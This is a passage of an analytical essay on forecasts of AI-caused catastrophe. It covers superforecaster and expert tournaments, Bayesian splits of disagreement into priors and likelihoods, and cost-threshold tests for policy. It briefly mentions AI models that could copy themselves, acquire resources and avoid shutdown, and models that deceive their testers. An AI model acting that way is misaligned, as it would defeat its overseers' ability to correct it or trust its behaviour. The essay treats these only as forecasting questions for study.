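The averages differ so much because the answers are widely spread, from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th. The reanalysis leaves out seven answers of exactly zero, six of them from superforecasters. Replacing those zeros with one in a million would lower the geometric mean from 0.4% to 0.3%, so in this sample the zeros matter much less than the decision to use a geometric mean.

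A bettor who trusts every participant equally would use the arithmetic mean, which gives a risk many times higher than the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. Someone who thinks the participants who forecast 37% are badly mistaken has good reason to prefer the median, but that choice depends on a judgement about those participants.

The institute's 95% intervals can make the medians look firmer than they are. For the superforecasters' estimate of extinction from all causes, the top of the interval is only about twice the bottom. But the interval measures how precisely the sample locates the median superforecaster's answer, not how much superforecasters disagree or how unsure each of them is.

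### Assuming that AGI arrives

The survey after the tournament asked participants for the probability of human extinction by 2100, assuming that people develop AGI by 2070. The median was 1% for superforecasters and 6% for AI experts. Hadshar compares these with the same people's earlier figures of 0.225% and 2%, and concludes that superforecasters more than quadruple their estimate of extinction from AI when they assume AGI.

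The comparison may be misleading, because the earlier question was about extinction caused by AI and the later one, as she quotes it, was about extinction from any cause. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the tournament's medians for extinction from all causes by 2100 as 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts, the same as the answers to the later question, which assumes AGI. If participants took the later question literally, assuming AGI made almost no difference to their estimates.

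They may well have taken it to be about AI, given the context. If so, the superforecasters' two answers are consistent only if they put the chance of AGI by 2070 at about 22% or less, since 22.5% of 1% is already 0.225%. The superforecasters who answered Carlsmith's questions for Good Judgment put that chance at 40%, though they were asked separately and the definitions may differ.

### Why the groups stayed apart

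The institute had hoped that participants would change one another's minds, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion. The gap between the two sides' medians should therefore be much the same at an early stage as at a late one. When the forecasts were made probably matters more, because forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

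Karger and colleagues consider two accounts of how the participants reasoned. If participants weighed evidence about the distant future as Bayes' rule requires, their failure to converge is puzzling. It is less puzzling if they looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely the longer it would be before anyone could prove them wrong. Two findings fit the second account. The participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried other participants were.

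I'd expect the first of these findings even from

 people who reason well but think AI becomes dangerous only past a level that it won't reach for years. The overestimate is harder to explain that way, though it may be no more than the common habit of assuming that others share one's views.

Participants have offered more ordinary explanations for why the groups didn't converge. One recalled that superforecasters and experts met only after months of work, when effort was flagging and nobody had to post in the forum. Another doubted that written comment threads could settle such complicated questions, and had wanted to set up calls. Better conditions might not have been enough, because a 2023 follow-up by the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, and they also stayed far apart. After two months, the concerned group's median estimate of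 the risk of AI catastrophe was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

The participants most and least worried about AI also largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators. This limits how much events can settle the argument, because an outcome favors one side only if the two sides had different expectations about it.

### The first scores

By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares them with the forecasts. Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

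Both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
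| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The four results aren't independent, because they all depend on how fast AI improved in general. Treating them as roughly one result favours the experts' view of AI progress by around 3 to 1, rather than the roughly 65 to 1 that independent results would give.

The two groups' median estimates for AI extinction were 0.38% and 3%. Weighting them equally gives an average of 1.7%. Weighting the higher median 3 to 1 gives 2.3%, and weighting it 65 to 1 gives about 3%. No weighting of the two medians can give more than 3%, so a higher estimate needs some other justification.

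The climate questions are a reason to be cautious about that shift. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts were also less accurate than superforecasters on how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but were more accurate only in AI. They may have expected faster progress because they know their fields better, or because people who work on a technology tend to be hopeful about it.

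Forecasters in a later survey predicted AI progress more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where the actual score was 40.7%. The median forecast was too high on one software test and too low on tests of hacking and computer use. These forecasts looked only about a year ahead, less far than the tournament's, so the survey doesn't show that people have become better at predicting AI over several years.

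### From 2025 to 2100

The institute also checked whether participants who were more accurate on short-range questions gave higher or lower estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So far, a forecaster's short-range accuracy gives little reason to prefer their estimate for 2100.

With 38 questions and participants of similar accuracy, the test could have missed a modest relationship, so the result doesn't establish that skill doesn't matter. The questions also differ in kind from the question of human extinction. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicts no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. The same rule would be right about human extinction every year until extinction happened.

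Years without an AI catastrophe would do little to show whether the superforecasters or the AI experts made better forecasts. The superforecasters gave a 99.99% chance of no catastrophe by 2030 and the experts gave 99.65%, so if none happens by then, the likelihood ratio would favour the superforecasters by only 1.003 to 1. If none happens by the end of the century, the ratio would still be only about 1.1 to 1. A catastrophe by 2030 would favour the experts by 35 to 1.

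Questions about AI itself could tell us more. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and experts 9%, so a yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to 1. Even a yes would be evidence about the speed of AI progress, and someone could accept it and still doubt that fast progress leads to catastrophe.

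### The panel since 2025

In 2025 the institute began monthly surveys of a larger panel made up of experts (computer scientists, economists and people from the technology industry), superforecasters and members of the public. In the panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (2025)*, about half the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and half from each expert's own uncertainty. The spread of their single best guesses would have shown only the disagreement.

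The ninth survey, in May and June 2026, used the tournament's threshold for catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers under two assumptions about AI progress by 2030. In the slow case, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid case, it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work.

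| AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 AI experts, no assumption | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| 2026 experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| 2026 experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Even assuming rapid progress, the 2026 figure for 2100 is slightly below the one AI experts gave in 2022 without that assumption. This difference doesn't show that experts have become less worried, because the 2026 panel has different members from a wider range of fields, and the 2022 figure came from 30 people.

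The two 2026 rows also can't be combined into one estimate using the panel's forecasts of how fast AI will progress. The panel's first survey asked what share of panellists would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality. The Forecasting Research Institute at first presented the answers as probabilities, but corrected this after readers objected to its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. A forecast share can be very different from a probability, because someone who is sure that 30% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario is also sure that most won't. Readers with their own probabilities for the scenarios can still combine the rows. For example, with a 25% chance of rapid progress and a 75% chance of slow progress, the risk by 2100 would be 4%.

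Superforecasters have recently raised their estimates of AI's impact more than experts have. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) follows 264 panellists who rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in mid-2025 and again nine months later, on a ten-level scale where electricity is an 8. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, so the gap between them halved. The two groups did not go through months of debate between the surveys, but AI improved a great deal in that time.

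Superforecasters and experts now also give similar dates for AGI, with medians of 2047 and 2050 respectively, assuming it arrives this century. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes an earlier survey in which the two groups' answers about AI research were also mostly close. Where they differed, the experts expected more progress.

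The superforecasters were, if anything, more worried than the experts about moderate disasters. They put the chance that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 at 70%, compared with the experts' 62%. In their written reasons, panellists still disagree about whether disasters of that size would push governments to act before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Lifland and the Good Judgment superforecasters differed most on much the same point in Carlsmith's chain of premises.

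## How much of the disagreement is starting point and how much is evidence?

Superforecasters and AI experts spent months on the same questions and arguments and still ended far apart. They may have started from different priors, read the evidence differently, or both. On the log-odds scale, the difference in priors and the difference in how they read the evidence add up to the gap. Someone who knew both could say that a disagreement was, for example, 70% starting point and 30% evidence, but published estimates give only the final number.

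### Splitting a 250-fold gap

If two people, Anna and Ben, both follow Bayes' rule, then

log(Anna's odds / Ben's odds) = log(Anna's prior odds / Ben's prior odds) + log(Anna's likelihood ratio / Ben's likelihood ratio)

Suppose Anna puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and Ben puts it at 0.1%. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports final medians close to these for the concerned and sceptical groups in the 2023 follow-up to the tournament. Anna's odds are 1 to 4 and Ben's are 1 to 999, so they differ by a factor of about 250. The table shows three ways they could have reached these estimates.

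| Source of the gap | Anna's prior | Anna's likelihood ratio | Ben's prior | Ben's likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prior | 2.4% | 10 | 0.01% | 10 |
| All likelihood | 1% | 25 | 1% | 0.1 |
| Half each | 1.6% | 16 | 0.1% | 1 |

In every row, Anna ends at 20% and Ben at 0.1%, so their odds differ by a factor of about 250. If the gap is all prior, they agree that the evidence multiplies the odds by ten, so discussing it further won't bring them closer, and they would have to argue about reference classes instead. If the gap is all likelihood, they agree on reference classes, but Anna thinks the evidence points strongly towards catastrophe and Ben thinks it points away. If the gap is split evenly on the log scale, each source contributes a factor of about 16, since 16 × 16 is roughly 250.

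The shares can fall below 0% or above 100%. If Ben had started out more worried than Anna, at 10% to her 1%, and then divided his odds by 111 because he found the evidence reassuring, the priors would account for −43% of the gap and the likelihood ratios for 143%.

We can't tell which of these stories is true from the two final estimates alone, because each estimate depends on two unknown numbers, a prior and a likelihood ratio. Whatever priors we guess for Anna and Ben, some pair of likelihood ratios will produce 20% and 0.1%.

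### Where the evidence begins

Even if Anna and Ben explained their reasoning completely, how much of their disagreement comes from the starting point and how much from the evidence would depend on what we call "the evidence". Suppose both begin at 0.1%, perhaps because of how long humanity has survived, and then consider two facts. The first is that companies are trying to build agents more capable than people, and the second is how AI models have behaved since 2020. Anna gives the first a likelihood ratio of 50 and the second a ratio of 5. Ben thinks neither fact matters and gives both a ratio of 1.

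| What counts as evidence | Anna's prior | Ben's prior | Share of the gap due to priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both facts | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Only the models' behaviour | 4.8% | 0.1% | 71% |
| Only what happens from now on | 20% | 0.1% | 100% |

Anna and Ben hold the same views in all three rows, so a claim that the AI debate is "mostly about priors" means little unless the person making it says which evidence the priors leave out.

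Rosenberg and colleagues report that the sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began from the fact that less intelligent species have often died out after a more intelligent one arrived. These starting points are priors if only AI research counts as evidence. But both groups know the same history, so a forecaster who also counts that history as evidence would say the groups interpret the same evidence differently.

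Bayes' rule describes how to respond to observations, but people also change their minds when they hear arguments. A perfect reasoner wouldn't, because she would already have worked out everything that follows from what she knows. One way to apply the rule to arguments is to treat the existence of a persuasive argument as an observation, and ask how often arguments that persuasive turn up for true claims and for false ones.

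Suppose Anna and Ben agree that 60% of true claims of this kind are backed by an argument as persuasive as the one for AI catastrophe. Anna thinks only 2% of false claims are, so her likelihood ratio is 30. Ben thinks 50% are, so his is 1.2. This alone would account for 58% of their gap. The numbers are invented, but people probably do differ in this way. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments are much use in forecasting.

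### What conditional forecasts reveal

A conditional forecast can measure one of the missing numbers directly. If someone states their probability of catastrophe now and their probability if some event E happens, then

likelihood ratio for E = odds of catastrophe given E / current odds of catastrophe

Rosenberg and colleagues collected such forecasts from their 11 sceptical and 11 concerned participants. They defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, which leaves out futures where many people survive under AI control. Two of the possible events, both with a deadline of 2030, show how differently the groups would react.

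In one, ARC Evals (now METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities) or a similar group concludes that the best models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. In the other, researchers find a theoretical solution to the alignment problem that most people who have thought carefully about it agree should work. A panel chosen by the concerned side would judge whether that had happened.

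| Event by 2030 | Group | Chance of the event | Risk now | Risk if it happens | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities confirmed | Concerned | 25% | 25% | 25% | 1 |
| Dangerous abilities confirmed | Sceptics | 1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10 |
| Alignment solution | Concerned | 5% | 25% | 2% | 0.06 |
| Alignment solution | Sceptics | 5% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 |

The finding about dangerous abilities would multiply the sceptics' odds by ten and leave the concerned group's unchanged, reducing the gap in odds from about 330-fold at the start of the project to 33-fold. An alignment solution would divide the concerned group's odds by about 16 and leave the sceptics' unchanged, reducing the gap to about 20-fold. If both happened and the effects simply multiplied, the groups would nearly agree, with the concerned group at 2% and the sceptics at 1%. The forecasters didn't give estimates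 for combinations of events, so we don't know whether they would accept these figures.

Both groups think the finding about dangerous abilities is very unlikely. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning whether it occurs would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair from the two groups, measured in percentage points. A small average change is hard to avoid when one estimate is very low. Someone at 0.1% can't give more than a 10% chance to an event that would raise their estimate to 1%, because that event alone would then contribute more than 0.1%.

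A likelihood ratio of 1 can have several explanations. The concerned participants may already have assumed that AI systems would gain these abilities, so they would learn little about the final outcome from having this confirmed. The sceptics may have expected developers to solve alignment anyway, or they may have thought that a solution on paper has little to do with whether everyone dies.

These ratios are rough because each one compares separate group medians, so it may not match any individual forecaster's ratio. The time available for answering also seems to matter. When the forecasters spent about ten minutes on a slightly different version of the dangerous-abilities question, the sceptics' median risk if the event happened was 0.25%, a likelihood ratio of 2.5. In the version that took about an hour, the median was 1%, a ratio of 10.

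Conditional forecasts also measure only how someone expects to interpret future evidence, so they give no direct information about the effect of evidence already counted. Measuring that effect requires estimates recorded before and after the evidence arrived. The 2023 project provides a small example because it ran just after the release of GPT-4, while governments were starting to respond. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, multiplying the odds by 0.75, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, multiplying the odds by 1.2. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates gave the policy response as their reason.

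The gap narrowed by about 8% on the log scale over the project's two months. Some of the movement had nothing to do with the news, so even this isn't a clean measurement. If forecasters recorded their estimates and reasons every year, it would gradually become possible to separate how they read the evidence from where they started.

### When should honest people agree?

Estimates can differ because forecasters have different evidence, interpret the same evidence differently or start from different priors. A different theory explains each cause, and each theory relies on an assumption that may not hold for AI.

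Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that if two people who follow Bayes' rule have the same prior, and their current estimates are common knowledge between them, those estimates must be equal, even if the two have seen different evidence. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

For example, two engineers both start at 10%. One listens to the old pipe, hears a hiss and moves to 53%. The other listens on another day, hears nothing and moves to 2.4%. When they compare estimates, each can work out what the other heard, because they know the prior and how the device works. Combining the hiss with the silence brings both to 19%, so they can't rationally keep disagreeing once they have talked.

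If one of them had started at 1% instead, the same exchange would leave them at 19% and 2%. The assumption of a common prior is therefore essential. The economist John Harsanyi defended it by arguing that people with the same information should hold the same probabilities. Critics reply that coherence doesn't require this.

The forecasters in the 2023 project knew each other's estimates and kept their own. If they were reasoning as Aumann's theorem requires, they must have had different priors. They may also have made mistakes, or suspected each other of making them. Unshared evidence is less likely to explain most of the gap, because the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and Rosenberg and colleagues found that each side could summarise the other's best arguments well. Still, participants could summarise an argument well without knowing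 everything that makes its supporters believe it.

Leonard Savage and others showed that people with different priors will almost certainly converge if they see enough of the same evidence and agree how probable it is under each hypothesis. But Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz found in *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning* (2016) that if people are even slightly unsure how to interpret the evidence, an unlimited amount of it may not lead them to agree.

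Suppose the two engineers listen to one pipe ten thousand times and hear a hiss 40% of the time. Neither fully trusts the manufacturer's figures for the device, so they interpret that rate differently. One thinks a faint leak is three times as likely as an intact pipe to produce it. The other thinks an intact pipe beside a busy road is three times as likely as a leak to produce it. If both started with a 10% probability of a leak, they end at 25% and 3.6%. Another ten thousand recordings would not narrow the gap, because the engineers already know the rate and disagree only about how strongly it indicates a leak.

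Tests of AI systems could produce the same deadlock. More testing can establish how often models deceive their testers, but not how often they would do so in a world heading for catastrophe, because nobody has a set of such worlds to compare.

People who see the same evidence can change their beliefs in opposite directions. Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp showed in *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* (2014) that this is compatible with Bayes' rule if the evidence also depends on a second uncertain factor about which people have different priors. Without a second factor, people who agree how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis must change their beliefs in the same direction.

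One of the 2023 forecasters described such a case. Large economic gains from AI might be reassuring, because they would suggest the systems were aligned well enough to be useful, or alarming, because they would show how capable the systems had become. Suppose Anna and Ben now both start at 10% and agree on every number in this table.

| If it is true that... | Chance of rapid growth before a catastrophe | Chance of rapid growth with no catastrophe |
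|---|---|---|
| Only well-controlled AI can do much useful work | 10% | 40% |
| Poorly controlled AI can do it too | 80% | 20% |

Anna and Ben differ only about which row describes the world, and both treat which row is right as unrelated to how likely a catastrophe is. Anna gives the first row a 10% chance, and Ben gives it 90%. If rapid growth arrives, Anna's likelihood ratio is 3.3 and her probability of catastrophe rises to 27%, while Ben's ratio is 0.45 and his probability falls to 4.7%. Both have followed the rule, and an observer would say that they read the evidence differently, but the difference comes from their priors about how useful badly controlled AI can be.

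Trust in experts can work in the same way. If the tournament's superforecasters came to put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%, but the median concerned participant's would rise only from 25% to 28%. If at least three of five named alignment researchers said their own estimates had halved, the concerned median would fall from 25% to 6%, but the sceptics' median wouldn't change. Each group would treat a change of mind among people it trusts as strong evidence about AI, and that trust is itself a prior formed before the study.

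The theorems show that people can disagree persistently, and even increasingly, without any of them being irrational. This doesn't prove that actual forecasters are reasoning well.

### What people dispute when they dispute extinction

Probabilities alone don't show which beliefs cause people to disagree. *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) looked for those beliefs in transcripts of long interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many prominent AI researchers and executives. Two language models separately broke each guest's argument into a conclusion and its premises, and a third reconciled their versions. The models then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments on the same subject.

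The 2026 revision of the study included 9,182 such pairs about existential risk, and the models classified 7,526 of them as having incompatible conclusions. For each incompatible pair, the models looked for conflicting premises and then for the roots, meaning conflicts that would remain if the speakers settled all the others. One pair can have several roots. Truong and colleagues compared the mix of root types with the mix they would expect if conflicts fell on premises in proportion to how common each type was.

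| Type of premise | Share of roots | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| Causal (what leads to what) | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast (what will happen) | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Factual (what is or was the case) | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Evaluative (what is good or bad) | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Causal claims and forecasts together make up about two-thirds of the roots of disputes. Facts were the most common kind of premise, but they were at the root of disputes only half as often as expected from their number. Disagreements about definitions make up the rest.

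For example, the models found seven conflicts between the arguments of Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, who were at opposite ends of the range in the first section. Three of the conflicts are roots. The first is that LeCun expects capable AI to arrive gradually, so that people can add safeguards as they go, while Yampolskiy expects systems that keep modifying themselves beyond anyone's control. The second is over LeCun's view that well-behaved AI systems could defeat rogue ones. The third is over his view that people always find countermeasures to new technology, to which Yampolskiy replies that an existential risk gives no second chance. The other four conflicts, including one about whether AI can be made reliably obedient, follow from the first.

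This suggests that the two sides mostly agree on the facts but disagree about what they imply for the future. In Bayesian terms, they seem to differ more in their likelihood ratios and their priors about how the world works than in their evidence. However, the method doesn't account for the size of the gap between two people's probabilities, so a root of disagreement that changes someone's estimate by a factor of two counts as much as one that changes it by a factor of 200.

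The label "factual" is also loose. It covers anything a speaker asserts about the present or past without giving a reason, including Yampolskiy's claim that controlling superintelligence is impossible, which nobody can look up. The result depends on the procedure too. The December 2025 version of the study allowed only one root disagreement per pair, and the root for LeCun and Yampolskiy was whether people can control advanced AI, which was classed as factual. Two human reviewers found no invented claims in the revised extraction, but they were checking what the models had extracted from each speaker, which is easier than deciding which disagreement comes first.

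All of the material comes from one podcast, whose host chooses the guests, and people may believe things for reasons they don't give in an interview. A few dozen arguments can generate thousands of pairs, so the 7,526 disagreements are far from independent. Truong and colleagues allow for this overlap in their statistics, but they can't adjust for the views of people who never appeared on the podcast.

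The 2023 project supports the emphasis on forecasts, particularly forecasts of speed. When asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population and very low wellbeing, the sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%, a difference in odds of a factor of 1.6. Both groups put the chance that AI will outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 at about 90%, but the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Different priors about how fast the world can change would produce the pattern that Rosenberg and colleagues found, whereas different priors about whether AI is dangerous at all should have produced a large gap over the thousand years too.

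### Does knowing more mean worrying more?

Part of the disagreement comes from different evidence if some experts worry less because they haven't encountered the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people with machine learning experience how well they knew several AI safety ideas and how much they agreed with statements about risk.

Most respondents knew little about the specialised ideas. 21% said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Respondents who knew these ideas better tended to be more concerned. Among those who knew the idea of scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. People who knew more about instrumental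 convergence were also less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated (correlation −0.23).

Familiarity with the idea is only weakly correlated with the answers. It accounts for about 5% of their variation, so most of the disagreement must come from elsewhere. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting its premises.

The reverse is equally plausible, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety. Those who read the arguments and find them weak may stop reading and never learn the vocabulary. The sample also makes the correlation hard to interpret. About 9% of respondents were safety researchers, most of whom Field recruited through a fellowship in AI safety. They know the terms and rarely think the concerns are overstated. Such a small group can create a correlation across the whole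 sample even if familiarity makes no difference among everyone else. Only about 10% of the people invited replied, and those interested in the subject were probably more likely to reply.

The survey also included an experiment in which Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short texts, so the results don't depend on who chose to read what. Three of the texts were warnings about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. People became slightly more concerned after reading, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance and were similar for all four texts. Only 87 people got past this stage, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Reading a short text also teaches people much less than studying a field does.

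Longer exposure hasn't closed the gap either. The Harvard talk moved its audience only slightly, and the 2023 sceptics hardly moved even after reading introductory material on AI risk and questioning experts. But that project's organisers chose sceptics who still gave low estimates after a four-month tournament, which probably excluded anyone easily persuaded. A better test would take AI researchers who know little about safety, randomly assign half of them to spend several weeks on the arguments for and against, and compare their estimates with those of the other half.

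## Which decisions survive the uncertainty?

Governments and companies have to make decisions about AI while forecasters still disagree about the risk. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), waiting for consensus isn't viable, because the disagreement may last until events settle it. But some decisions can be made without resolving the disagreement, because they come out the same whether the risk is 0.1% or 20%.

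### The case for ignoring the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should leave these probabilities out of policy. They see no suitable reference class for AI catastrophe, and they consider the other ways a forecaster could justify a number to a sceptic. Astronomers can partly deduce the risk from asteroids, because they can estimate how often large impacts happen from thousands of recorded small ones and use physics to work out how large an impact would cause a global disaster. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond.

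That leaves personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record isn't enough reason to trust a forecaster, because it can't reveal a habit of overrating rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything, but one never gives an answer below 1%. They calculate that we would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster scores higher.

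Those figures assume that the two forecasters answer different questions, so chance differences between the questions outweigh the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough, or about 1,000 if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%. Even 1,000 is several times the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament, and skill at forecasting other rare events might not carry over to AI.

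Their other argument, about legitimacy, is that a government that restricts people's freedom should be able to explain why. A forecaster's guess of 10% is a poor explanation to give a company that wants to publish its model. They also doubt that policymakers understand the numbers. For example, Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%.

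Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should adopt policies that work across a range of estimates and do some good "even if the risk is negligible". They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk.

### Can anyone do without a number?

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied that "negligible" is a forecast too, but one that readers can interpret in very different ways. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) gives the invasion of Ukraine as an example of an event that was usefully forecast without a clear reference class. In December 2021 Metaculus users put the chance that Russia would invade before 2023 at 34%. They had raised it to 70% by 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion, while some commentators still insisted Russia wouldn't invade. This is good evidence for putting numbers on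 unusual events, but weaker evidence for forecasts of extinction, because Metaculus users could watch the crisis develop and learned the outcome within weeks.

Aryeh Englander, commenting under the 2024 essay, asked how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions would increase the risk if nobody can estimate it. He accepts that policies should do some good if the risk is negligible, but thinks they should also do some good if it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom, but that doesn't tell a government which policy will turn out better.

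A government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to accept or reject each proposal. Each decision makes sense only for some probabilities of catastrophe, which a simple calculation can identify.

### The threshold test

Suppose a measure costs C and reduces the risk p of a loss L by a fraction e. It prevents an expected loss of e × p × L, so it's worth taking when

p > C / (eL)

Suppose a government values avoiding an AI catastrophe at $100 trillion. A cheap measure, such as a system for reporting dangerous incidents, costs $1 billion and cuts the risk by a relative 2% (from 10% to 9.8%, for example). A costly one, such as strict licensing of advanced models, costs $2 trillion, mostly in lost benefits, and cuts the risk by a relative 40%. The cheap measure is worth its cost if the risk is above 0.05%, and the costly one if it is above 5%. All these figures are invented.

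| Risk without the measure | Expected loss the cheap measure prevents (cost $1 billion) | Expected loss the costly measure prevents (cost $2 trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $2 billion | $40 billion |
| 1% | $20 billion | $400 billion |
| 5% | $100 billion | $2 trillion |
| 20% | $400 billion | $8 trillion |

The cheap measure is worth taking if the risk is anywhere between 0.1% and 20%, but the costly one is worth taking only if the risk is above 5%. A government that accepts these costs and effects but rejects the costly measure is therefore acting as if the risk were below 5%, whether or not it trusts forecasts.

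The other inputs can matter as much as the probability. If the cheap measure cuts the risk by only 0.2%, its threshold rises to 0.5%, and the decision to adopt it also depends on which estimate in the range is used. If the costly measure cuts the risk by only 4%, its threshold is 50%, and even someone who puts the risk at 20% should reject it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also dispute these inputs. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that nobody can reliably quantify the benefits lost to restrictions, or even be sure that restrictions would lower the risk. If restrictions raised the risk, e would be negative and no value of p could justify them. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they add that models anyone can download are only months behind the best ones, so restrictions gain little time and governments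 would have to keep tightening them. Someone who accepts these arguments could put the risk at 20% and still oppose the restrictions.

The value of p also has to be the risk without the measure under consideration. A reader of the 2024 essay gave the example of an asteroid. If we were sure of diverting any asteroid that threatened us, we could put the risk at almost zero, but that would be no reason to cancel the diversion. The reader thought AI has no natural baseline like the asteroid's, because companies make their systems controllable as part of making them useful. The threshold test needs only the risk if this one measure is missing and everyone else behaves as expected, but published estimates rarely give even that. Carlsmith's 5%, for instance, already allows for decades of safety research and for people's responses to early accidents.

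Many of the measures that look safe to take are inexpensive. Narayanan and Kapoor's "no regret" policies include early warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more research on AI risks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists evaluation standards, monitoring and safety research. Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's other proposals are less clearly safe. They favour open releases of models because wide access helps defenders and prevents a few companies from gaining too much power. But they acknowledge that open releases could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Whether open releases help or harm therefore depends on the question that divides the forecasters.

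### Using a range of priors

People who distrust a single number can instead represent their belief as a set of probabilities, an approach called imprecise probability. The economist John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that the probabilities of some arguments can't be given numerical values, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, and later philosophers developed the approach. The usual way to update the set, according to the encyclopedia's main entry, *Imprecise Probabilities*, is to apply Bayes' rule to each probability separately and collect the results.

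Someone who accepts any prior from 0.1% to 10% will have a range of estimates after seeing evidence. The table compares that range with the two thresholds for different kinds of evidence.

| Likelihood ratio of the evidence | Range afterwards | Cheap measure (0.05%) | Costly measure (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence either way) | 0.1% to 10% | Take it | No verdict |
| 10 | 1% to 53% | Take it | No verdict |
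| 100 | 9% to 92% | Take it | Take it |
| 0.1 | 0.01% to 1.1% | No verdict | Reject it |

A range of probabilities can't settle a decision if the threshold for acting falls inside it, whatever the range's width. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100 gives the widest range in the table, yet every probability in it supports both measures. The reassuring evidence gives the narrowest range, but the threshold for the cheap measure falls inside it. For the costly measure, any likelihood ratio between about 0.47 and 53 leaves the decision unsettled.

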